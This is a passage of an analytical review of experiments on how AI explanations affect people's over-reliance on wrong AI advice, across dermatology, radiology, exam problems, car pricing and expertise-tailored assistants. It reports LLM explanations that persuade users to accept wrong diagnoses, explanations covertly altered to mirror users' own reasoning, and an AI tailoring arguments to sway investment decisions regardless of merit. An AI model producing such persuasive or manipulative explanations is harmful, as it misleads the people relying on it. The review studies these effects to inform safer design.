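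### Skin diagnosis by lay people and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran two experiments on diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12.

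Some people saw only the AI's diagnosis and how confident it was. Others saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by an LLM. Compared with judging alone, their accuracy changed by these percentage points:

| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
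| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. The losses in the middle column therefore show over-reliance, measured as how much more often people made these mistakes with the AI than they would have alone. Written reasons produced both the largest gain and the largest loss, because people followed the AI more whether or not it was right. When the AI was wrong, written reasons did significantly more harm than the diagnosis alone (*p* = 0.035).

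Written reasons came out ahead overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, they would balance when

4.8*p* = 6.5(1 − *p*)

which gives an AI accuracy *p* of about 58%. Below that, people would do better without the reasons.

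The LLM rarely invented features and more often pointed to ones that were ambiguous or only partly present in the photograph. For one harmless but unusual mole that the AI had called melanoma, the LLM's reason was that the mole's two halves didn't match. Physicians look for asymmetry as a sign of melanoma, so the reason sounds convincing to someone who doesn't know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. Lay people also readily followed poor written reasons. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated its explanation as low in quality, people with written reasons did 11.7 points better than people with heat maps. Following the reasons helped them here, but it suggests they weren't judging the reasons' quality.

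The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They had to name up to three possible conditions for each photograph in their own words, without the patient's history. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Their accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Written reasons helped them least, adding 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the AI's diagnosis with no explanation, though this difference wasn't significant.

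In Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu offers an explanation for the contrast. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an opinion. The data engineer and the trainee from the earlier example could differ in the same way, if the engineer thinks about her reports before she reads the reply.

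### Were the physicians really harder to mislead?

The physicians' results don't show how often they accepted wrong diagnoses. In a task with hundreds of possible answers, people who would rarely be right on their own can accept the AI's mistakes at almost any rate without becoming less accurate. Suppose the AI gives 100 wrong diagnoses, and physicians working alone would have been right about 10 of those cases. If they keep their 10 right answers and switch to the AI's diagnosis in the other 90, their over-reliance is 90%, but their accuracy is still 10%.

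Xu and colleagues acknowledge that we can't compare the two groups directly, because they also did different tasks. To separate expertise from the task, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted a participant as "deferential" if that person was right only on cases where the AI was also right. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (*p* = 0.037).

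But this measure partly captures a lack of knowledge. A person who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get two given cases both wrong 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885). If the AI was also wrong about those two cases, that person would probably be misclassified as deferential. Students know less, so more of them would fall into this category even if they followed the AI no more often than physicians did.

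Xu and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's and half to see the AI's first, which allows a cleaner comparison. Among physicians given written reasons, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first. With only about 19 physicians in each combination of explanation and order, this gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, it matters for chat assistants, because their users usually see the answer before forming their own.

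Written reasons from the AI seemed to help physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. Among lay people, written reasons weakened this link when the AI was wrong. An explanation could therefore help experts know when to ask for a second opinion, even if it doesn't improve their diagnoses.

A 2026 experiment with radiologists measured over-reliance more directly, by recording how often their diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of experience each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The others had help from an LLM, GPT-4, in one of three formats:

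| | Wrong diagnoses followed | AI's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25.0–30.6% | 75% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 63.3–80.0% | 65% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% | 80% |

The ranges cover wrong diagnoses with both accurate and inaccurate explanations. For the ranked list, the table counts only the top diagnosis. Even specialists accepted between a quarter and four-fifths of the AI's wrong diagnoses, depending on how it presented them.

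Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning from the AI were the most accurate, 12.2 points ahead of those who worked alone and 7.2 ahead of those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them find errors. The table gives little support for this, since these radiologists followed about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw almost no reasoning. They also received better advice from the AI. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, but it did have one in a separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness (*p* = 0.016).

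The result for the ranked list is more striking because doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so radiologists stop considering others. In their example, the list also explained why each alternative was less likely than the top diagnosis, which makes it an argument for that diagnosis. But the AI made different mistakes in each format, seven with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning, and the mistakes in the list may simply have been more believable.

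### Explanations that encourage agreement

Written explanations also increase agreement outside medicine. In the experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions after seeing an LLM's answer, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither:

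| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| With an explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| With links to sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| With both | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people reject fewer right answers but accept more wrong ones. Links to sources reduced both kinds of mistake, but adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit when the answer was wrong.

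It is harder to say how the links worked, because 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the AI's answer was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they did not. But those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, and the researchers warn that bad ones could make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

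The questions were so hard that almost everyone in this experiment was a novice. The results fit the dermatology findings for lay people, but they don't show how experts would have responded.

In an experiment on used-car prices, explanations increased agreement mainly when the AI was right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. An AI that was right 75% of the time gave a verdict on each, with or without a written explanation. People accepted 74.6% of its right verdicts with explanations and 69.9% without (*p* = 0.007). Over-reliance didn't differ significantly, as they accepted 62.3% of its wrong verdicts with explanations and 60.0% without (*p* = 0.515).

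The explanations may still have increased over-reliance moderately or reduced it a little. Converted into rates, the 95% confidence interval runs from people rejecting roughly 32% of wrong verdicts with explanations to roughly 44%. The cost-benefit account of checking gives no strong reason to expect a reduction, because the explanations showed how the AI had judged a car but gave people no new way to verify its price.

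Mishra and colleagues also found that information can persuade people even when it doesn't indicate whether an answer is right. Some participants saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications, alongside the overall verdict. When the two agreed, people who could see this rejected only 25.0% of wrong overall verdicts, compared with 37.5% for people who couldn't. But the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. The same model also produced both verdicts, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

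### Adding the case against an answer

If explanations persuade because they argue for the AI's answer, one remedy is to include arguments against it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each condition had 25 participants, who each judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment.

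Palod and colleagues mainly report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the two are related by

false trust = *O* ÷ (*O* + 1 − *U*)

where *O* is over-reliance and *U* is under-reliance, as before. The results were:

| | Right answers accepted | Over-reliance | False trust |
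|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Explanation supporting the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

(For the answer alone, the precision and recall figures in the same paper imply an over-reliance of about 53%.)

Over-reliance and false trust can move in opposite directions. Supporting explanations raised over-reliance by about 4 points but lowered false trust, because people also accepted many more right answers. By Palod and colleagues' own definition, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer, although they conclude that adding supporting explanations increases it.

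People who saw arguments for and against did best on both measures. They accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of everything. But each over-reliance figure comes from only about 100 judgments, so its standard error is about 5 points. The small increase with supporting explanations could easily be due to chance, and even the 11-point gap between supporting explanations and arguments on both sides isn't conclusive.

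This may also explain why the radiologists' ranked list did so badly while arguments on both sides did well. Both mentioned alternatives to the AI's answer, but the list included reasons to dismiss them, while the balanced explanation included reasons to doubt the AI's answer. For the trainee, naming two other ways to rename a field would probably help less than one sentence about how renaming it might break a report.

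Participants' judgments of helpfulness were a poor guide to which explanations actually helped them. They called the supporting explanation helpful in 83% of cases, more than any other type. When they called the AI's full reasoning helpful, they accepted its answer 86.7% of the time, although only half of the answers in the experiment were right. A developer who chose explanations by user satisfaction could easily pick ones that increase over-reliance.

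### Does the best explanation depend on experience?

Palod and colleagues asked people how well they knew each problem before showing them the AI's answer. The share of answers that people judged correctly depended on both their familiarity and the explanation:

| | Answer only | Supporting explanation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
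| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best without an explanation, and people who didn't know it did better with arguments on both sides. This looks like the expertise reversal effect from research on learning. If the finding held up, it would be a good reason to vary explanations by how much the user knows about the particular problem.

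These results are tentative because few people said they knew an answer immediately, and some of the percentages could come from as few as 13 judgments (8 of 13 is 61.5%). People who said they knew the answer also had to give it before they saw the AI's, while everyone else went straight to the AI. Committing to an answer first may partly explain their better results with the AI's answer alone. The published figures also don't show how many wrong answers each group saw, so we can't calculate over-reliance at each level of familiarity.

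The radiology experiment shows no sign of a reversal. Step-by-step reasoning tended to work best for radiologists with less than 12 years of experience and for those with more, as well as for generalists and for specialists working on cases in their own field. But all of them were trained radiologists, so their knowledge varied much less than it did between the trainee and the engineer. Explanations can help experts a little in dermatology too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations. But 20 of them did worse with explanations, and an average across all cases doesn't show whether the dermatologists accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes.

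Among the used-car buyers, people who scored higher on car expertise rejected more wrong verdicts. The effect was modest. By a rough conversion, someone one standard deviation above average would reject about 43% of wrong verdicts, compared with 39% for an average participant. The researchers couldn't assign expertise, so a related trait such as confidence may explain part of the difference.

Experience may matter differently when the AI's answer is right but its explanation is wrong. For example, an assistant could correctly tell the trainee how to rename a field but justify it with a false comparison. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, studied this problem with 136 people who identified birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and explanation. Each person saw both right and wrong explanations, either in words or as example images.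 Wrong explanations affected how people relied on the AI and how accurate the person and AI were together.

Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues argue that non-experts may be especially vulnerable because they lack the knowledge to check an explanation against a bird's habitat or the differences between males and females. Non-experts might also learn something false even when they choose the right species. The effect of an explanation's format also depended on people's cognitive style, meaning whether they process words or images more easily. An assistant that adjusts only to expertise would not account for this difference.

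In two of the three explanation formats, radiologists accepted correct diagnoses less often when the explanation was wrong. With the ranked list, they accepted 75.0% of correct diagnoses with wrong explanations and 87.7% of those with correct ones. A badly adapted explanation could therefore cause experts to under-rely on the AI.

### Different measures of expertise

These experiments measured expertise in several ways, and someone can be an expert by one measure and a novice by another:

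| Measure | Where researchers used it | Why it may not match knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Profession | Primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues | Alone, they named only 11.5% of the skin conditions correctly |
| Years of experience and specialty | Radiologists in Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues | A long career may have included few cases of a particular kind |
| Familiarity with one problem | Exam problems in Palod and colleagues | People who said they knew the answer still misjudged a fifth of the AI's answers when they saw no explanation |
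| Questionnaire about a subject | Car buyers in Mishra and colleagues | General knowledge of cars may not include the price of a particular model |

People's response to an AI can depend on how they rate their own expertise. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions. One group's AI always gave advice, while the other's sometimes held back. People who rated their own expertise highly accepted more of the advice they received when the AI sometimes held back, while people who rated it low tended to accept less.

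When an AI always gave advice, people who felt competent accepted less of it over time. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constantly comparing the advice with their own judgment tired them. All of the advice was sound, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance. It does show that the same design can have opposite effects on users who feel more expert and users who feel less expert, though the two groups may not differ in knowledge.

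The data engineer may be a novice with her company's reporting program, but she still counts as an expert by profession. She will also rate herself as one if she thinks her knowledge of databases covers that program. An assistant using either measure would then give her the short reply, even though she can't easily tell that it is wrong.

### Would simpler wording protect novices?

Different effects on novices and experts are a reason to consider giving them different explanations, but they don't show that tailoring would reduce over-reliance. Tailoring would reduce it only if the explanation that leads novices to accept the fewest wrong answers differs from the one that does so for experts. The same condition applies to tailoring levels of automation.

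The dermatology results don't have that pattern. Lay people lost the least accuracy to the AI's mistakes when they saw only its diagnosis, and physicians lost almost none with any explanation. A designer who cared only about those losses could give everyone the diagnosis alone, without tailoring. Judging by the averages, a designer who wanted the highest overall accuracy would give lay people written reasons (+7.7 points compared with +4.8) and physicians the diagnosis alone (+25.8 compared with +17.7). The differences in overall accuracy between formats weren't significant, but the two goals do conflict, because tailoring for accuracy would give written reasons to the group they mislead most.

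Xu and colleagues recommend tailoring explanations differently for the public and for clinicians. For the public, they suggest showing how uncertain the AI is about each case, presenting its answer as something a professional should confirm, or using similar photographs that people have to compare for themselves, rather than giving an easier or more persuasive explanation. For clinicians, they suggest a short rationale in routine cases and more evidence when the clinician disagrees with the AI. They didn't test these combinations. Their results for similar photographs were also mixed, and lay people over-relied on the AI more with these photographs than with the diagnosis alone.

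None of these experiments compared simple wording with technical wording. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* lists simplicity and jargon in explanations among the features its researchers didn't study. The closest evidence is that written reasons misled lay people more than heat maps did. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to how easily people take in a coherent story. If they're right, simpler wording could make the trainee more likely to accept a mistake. But a heat map and a paragraph differ in much more than readability, so this is only a reason for concern.

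Simpler wording could also help novices notice when an explanation contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, three of the wrong answers had self-contradictory explanations. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent (*p* = 0.002). With only three inconsistent explanations, the difference may have come partly from the questions, but it makes sense that a contradiction would help people who have no outside knowledge to check against.

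The trainee could catch a mistake this way if the assistant told her that renaming a field never affects reports and then, in step four, told her to update the reports. Clear wording would make the contradiction easier to see. The engineer's reply might be too short to include step four, so shortening answers for experts could remove the only sentence that would reveal the error.

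## What have tests of explanations adapted to the user found?

Tests have found that adapting explanations can change what people decide, but they have not shown that adapting them to expertise reduces over-reliance. The main trial of expertise-tailored explanations didn't measure how often people accepted wrong advice. Trials that did measure this adapted explanations to something other than expertise. The clearest reduction in over-reliance came from an assistant that gave reasons against its own answers when people trusted it most.

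| What the system adapted to | Participants | Did researchers measure acceptance of wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise, known from a person's role | 13 | No |
| Familiarity, assumed to grow with time | 40 | No, only supervision and trust |
| Trust, reported after every problem | 20 or 30 per group | Yes |
| Preferred format and past mistakes | 60 | Yes |
| Words the person considered relevant | 118 | Yes |
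| The person's own criteria for deciding | 167 | No, only agreement with the AI |
| Personality, or circumstances and values | 240 | No, because no answer was wrong |

### Expertise

Li and colleagues built an assistant for customer-data software and tested it with 16 of the software's users. Each person took two ten-minute exams, each with eight questions from the software's certification tests. They could ask a standard version of the assistant for help in one exam and a tailored version in the other. Three experts finished without any help, which left 13 people to analyse: five novices, four intermediates and four experts.

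Participants gave their role and experience, and the researchers used advice from experts in the software to convert these into an expertise level for each subject area. The assistant therefore didn't have to infer anyone's expertise, which kept classification mistakes from distorting the comparison. Novices got simpler, more detailed replies, experts got short, technical ones, and intermediates got a balance of the two. In a check before the trial, replies changed in the intended direction on reading difficulty and on jargon only about three-quarters of the time.

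| | Standard | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' score | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediates' score | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Experts' score | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| Overall score | 58.1% | 62.0% |
| Took the answer directly from the assistant | 47.3% | 23.1% |
| Worked the answer out from its reply | 18.2% | 34.6% |
| Guessed | 34.5% | 42.3% |

The scores cover only the few questions on which people consulted the assistant. The scores in the last three rows are consistent with totals of 55 and 52 answers, or about four per person in each exam, so two extra correct answers would produce the overall gain of 3.9 points. Weighting the three groups' scores by group size gives a gain of only 2.9 points.

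Li and colleagues suggest that tailoring may encourage deeper thinking, because people took fewer answers straight from the assistant and worked out more for themselves. That doesn't establish lower over-reliance, partly because the assistant had little chance to be wrong. While choosing the exam questions, one of the researchers tried them with the standard assistant and dropped any they couldn't answer correctly with its help. Participants must still have received some false replies, since experts were more likely than others to recognise and ignore them. But the results don't include how many replies were wrong or how often people accepted the wrong ones, so we can't calculate a rate of over-reliance.

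The shift away from direct answers is also ambiguous, because someone who works out an answer from a false reply has still accepted the reply. If the trainee reads that renaming a field never affects reports and concludes that deleting one is safe too, she would say that she had worked out the answer, but she would be relying on the error more heavily than if she had copied it.

The extra guesses don't show that people rejected the assistant's mistakes, either. People might guess because they distrust a reply, can't find the answer in it or are running out of time, and the tailored replies to novices were longer and slower to arrive. Counts worked out from the percentages suggest that the increase came from the four experts, who guessed on 6 of 11 answers with the standard assistant and 11 of 13 with the tailored one. Their scores also rose, so they probably weren't picking answers at random.

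Instead of estimating each user's expertise, a system can assume that everyone learns on the same schedule. In *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, Ibanez (2024) had 40 students supervise a simulated firefighting robot. For one group, the robot's explanations became more abstract as the work went on, but this made no significant difference to how the students supervised the robot or how much they trusted it. As with the model-based group in the 1996 complacency experiment, the change was based on an assumption about the typical person, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the explanations followed each student's actual knowledge.

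### Trust

People with the same expertise can differ in how readily they accept an AI's mistakes. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), all participants were equally expert at the task, but they over-relied on the AI at different rates, and each person's rate was stable throughout the experiment. Personality questionnaires barely predicted these rates. The researchers suggest observing how each person uses an AI and adjusting its help accordingly.

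In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tested a related idea, adapting explanations to the user's trust in the AI. Laypeople answered 30 school science questions each, and doctors made 30 diagnoses from written symptoms. For each problem, they first decided alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, made a final decision and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, which determined what they saw on the next problem.

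Doctors' trust in the AI predicted their mistakes fairly well. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% for the others.

The researchers therefore tried to counteract both low and high trust. When trust was below 5, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong, such as another illness that could explain the symptoms. These counter-explanations reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. In another experiment, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also helped. A ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did little for people with low trust.

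The best-known result from this work is a reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance, but that figure comes from the supporting explanations at low trust, which were meant to reduce under-reliance. The measure adds two rates together:

total inappropriate reliance = *O* + *U*

Someone who accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 50% of right ones has a total of 80%. If they then reject only 20% of right ones, the total drops by more than a third, although they accept just as many wrong answers. The relevant result for over-reliance is therefore the 10–23% from the counter-explanations.

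The method also worked with a real LLM. The model produced ten lines of reasoning for each science question and gave the most common conclusion as its answer. For people with high trust, the counter-explanation was reasoning that had led to the other answer, if there was any. Over-reliance at high trust was 42.4% with this method and 56.4% without it.

An expertise-tailored explanation normally makes an answer easier to take in, but here the assistant made its answer harder to accept, and only for people inclined to accept it. This method resembles the performance-based system in the 1996 experiment, which took automation away from people who were monitoring badly. Like most adaptive automation, it also responded to a user state that can change from one problem to the next. If the data engineer had come to trust the assistant after a month of good answers, this method would add a sentence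 on how renaming a field could break her reports.

Adapting the explanations seems to have mattered, because always showing counter-explanations was less useful. With an overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they never saw any. By contrast, people in the robot experiment by Akash and colleagues made the best decisions when they always had all the evidence. People may start to ignore a warning that comes with every answer, whereas the robot's thermal images showed something different each time.

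The comparison has some problems. A person's trust depends partly on what the assistant has already shown them, so people who still have high trust after several counter-explanations may differ from people with equally high trust who never saw one. When the researchers included every problem on which the person and the AI initially disagreed, the improvements were smaller but appeared in almost every setting. The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, which makes it harder to tell how much the text contributed.

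The method would be hard to apply in a real assistant, which would need to know how much each user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of earlier answers, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported. None of their methods scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for detecting moments of high or low trust. Their participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which chat users rarely do. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjust their reliance on an LLM to its reliability when they get this kind of feedback. In one of the experiments, reliance was already 83% on the first trial, and it might stay that high without feedback.

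*From Text to Trust* (2025) describes another approach, an algorithm that selects LLM-written analyses to nudge people towards a target decision. In one version of an income-prediction task, the selected analyses agreed with the AI's recommendation 59% of the time when the recommendation was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong. People therefore saw more arguments against the AI when its recommendation was wrong, but this depends on the algorithm estimating the right decision accurately.

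### Preferred explanations

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, tested whether an assistant should give people the kind of explanation they say they prefer. Participants directed a self-driving car through a simulated city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and justified it with a sentence, a picture with the important areas highlighted, or a decision tree (a branching diagram of yes-or-no tests). About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Participants had learned to recognise the faulty reasons that came with these, such as any mention of the weather.

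In the first study, 30 people used all three formats. They liked sentences best and accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with highlighted pictures. But individuals didn't perform best with their own preferred format. Decision trees were the least popular, yet people made fewer consecutive mistakes with them.

The second study, with 60 people, compared several ways of choosing a format for each person. The most elaborate one combined two sets of probabilities:

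chance of showing a format = λ × preference + (1 − λ) × performance

The system estimated preference from people's yes-or-no feedback on each format, and performance from their wrong turns with it. If a neural network predicted with high confidence that the person would choose the right direction, the weight on preference, λ, was high. Otherwise the system gave more weight to performance. For example, suppose a driver's preferences give highlighted pictures a probability of 70%, but their performance gives them only 20%. The system would show a highlighted picture 65% of the time if λ was 0.9 and 30% if λ was 0.2.

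Silva and colleagues did measure over-reliance, and found significantly more of it when the system followed preferences alone than when it balanced preference and performance (*p* = 0.02). As in Palod and colleagues' experiment, people's own ratings were a poor guide, because they gave the preference-only system more positive feedback while driving.

However, the balanced system did no better than giving everyone sentences. As with the dermatology explanations, using one good format for everyone might make tailoring unnecessary. Each comparison involved only about 15 people if the groups were equal, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The balanced system also needed to know the right turn in order to set λ, and a real assistant that knew the right turn could just recommend it.

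A person's preferences can also determine which parts of an explanation they see. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind its own judgment. Before starting, some participants listed words they considered important or said which of the AI's highlighted words were relevant. The system then greyed out highlights it predicted the person would find irrelevant, such as "this" and "movie".

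The AI was wrong about half of the 20 reviews, which made over-reliance easy to measure. Among the 118 participants, personal explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance (*p* = 0.06), and if anything, people who had listed their own words accepted the most wrong verdicts. They had listed only about 11 words each, mostly positive, so the system had little information to use. Most mistakes also came from two of the reviews, so the result may partly reflect an unlucky choice of reviews. People with personal explanations still rated the AI as more useful than people who saw every highlight did.

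In a second study with 161 people, Lai and colleagues selected the highlights in the same way for everyone, using the combined opinions of earlier participants. They report that selective explanations reduced over-reliance. The evidence for this must come from the second study, because the first found no such effect. The benefit therefore seems to have come from removing irrelevant words, not from fitting explanations to an individual.

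### Matching a person's own reasons

People may accept an answer more readily if it comes with reasons they already believe. In Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, 167 people made predictions with an AI's help, after first making some alone so that the researchers could estimate how much weight they gave to each piece of information. The AI's predictions stayed the same, but the explanations mixed its actual criteria with the person's:

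weight shown = (1 − α) × AI's weight + α × person's weight

The explanations showed people the AI's actual criteria when α was 0 and their own criteria, presented as the AI's, when α was 1. For example, if the AI gave education a weight of 20% in predicting someone's income and the participant gave it 80%, an explanation with α at 0.75 would show 65%. Each participant made 50 predictions with the AI's help, ten at each of five values of α, without knowing that the researchers had altered the explanations.

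People agreed with the AI significantly more at α of 0.75 and above, both when predicting whether someone earned over $50,000 and whether someone would want another date. For dating, agreement was already higher at 0.25. When people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, agreement didn't change significantly, but they trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with it. Yang and colleagues also report in the abstract that alignment made people more uniformly susceptible, so that differences between individuals mattered less.

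Agreement combines right and wrong advice, so it can't tell us how much over-reliance changed. With *p* as the share of the AI's answers that are right,

agreement = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)*O*

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a 5-point rise in agreement could come entirely from either a 6-point fall in under-reliance or a 25-point rise in over-reliance. There is some reason to suspect that over-reliance rose, because the researchers varied α at random, regardless of whether the AI was right, and the altered weights contained no new evidence about which predictions to reject.

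An explanation can be tailored to a user's expertise without misstating the assistant's reasons. But the reply to the trainee might compare a schema to a spreadsheet because she knows spreadsheets, even where the software works differently. She may be less likely to notice where the comparison fails the more it fits what she already believes. Most participants would probably want to know about such changes. In the reoffending task, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary, and 71.8% objected to the adjustment itself.

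Personal details can persuade people even when the evidence stays the same. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three drug companies as investments, discuss the ranking with GPT-5.4 and then rank the companies again. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers had assigned regardless of what the participant thought. It matched its manner to people's personality in one group, tied its arguments to their circumstances and values in a second, did both in a third and did neither in a fourth.

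When the AI tailored its explanations to people's circumstances, the share who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled. This tailoring did not detectably change how people rated the AI's correctness, trustworthiness or intelligence. Matching the explanations to people's personality didn't reliably change their decisions. This suggests that tone matters less than content, although tailoring to circumstances also changed how the explanations were presented. The AI used people's education and occupation to choose analogies and decide how many numbers to include, as an assistant tailoring to expertise might.

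None of the rankings was wrong, so the experiment couldn't measure over-reliance. But the AI's recommendation was unrelated to the person it was advising, so the extra persuasion didn't come from better advice. In an exploratory analysis, Rahman and colleagues also found that people who reported less investment expertise seemed easier to influence. If that holds for factual questions, tailored arguments could be most persuasive to the people least able to check them.

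In the experiment reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people asking for advice tended to prefer an AI advisor that appealed to their values but recommended a different decision from theirs. An assistant might therefore make counter-explanations more welcome by basing them on things the user cares about. However, the experiment measured which advisor people chose, not whether they then accepted wrong advice.

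### The missing trial

No trial appears to have both inferred users' expertise and planted errors in the AI's answers, although researchers have done each separately. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted misinformation into an LLM's answers and measured how much it influenced people's final work. The experiment also recorded what people did on screen, since someone who over-relies might copy a whole reply after a quick look, while a more careful person might read it through and paste only the relevant parts. It did not tailor the answers to expertise.

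A trial that could show whether expertise-tailored explanations reduce over-reliance would need:

- an assistant that estimates each person's expertise from the conversation;
- a separate test of what each person knows, so that researchers can identify wrong estimates;
- random assignment to tailored or standard replies, with novices and experts in both groups;
- the same false claims in both kinds of reply, and a count of how many each person accepts.

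Li and colleagues compared tailored and standard replies, but they assigned expertise by role and didn't plant errors. A study that planted errors would have to take some care to keep the false claims the same in both versions, because rewriting a reply could remove a mistake or add a sentence that contradicts it.

The trial would also have to be much larger. If people accepted 50% of the errors in standard replies and 40% in tailored ones, researchers would need about 385 independent judgments of each kind of reply to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But judgments by the same person aren't independent, especially if over-reliance is a fairly stable trait. If each person saw four errors, and judgments by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the trial would need about 154 people per version, or 308 in total. Detecting a 10-point difference between tailoring's effects on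 novices and experts would take about four times as many people.

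## How well can an assistant judge expertise, and what does a mistake cost?

An assistant can tell little about a user's expertise from a single question. It does better once the user has revealed some of what they know, but two recent systems that had this information still chose the wrong level on a five-level scale roughly 23% to 44% of the time. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how much a badly pitched explanation increases over-reliance. The main studies of expertise inference measured whether people liked or understood the replies, so we have to estimate this effect indirectly.

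### What an assistant can go on

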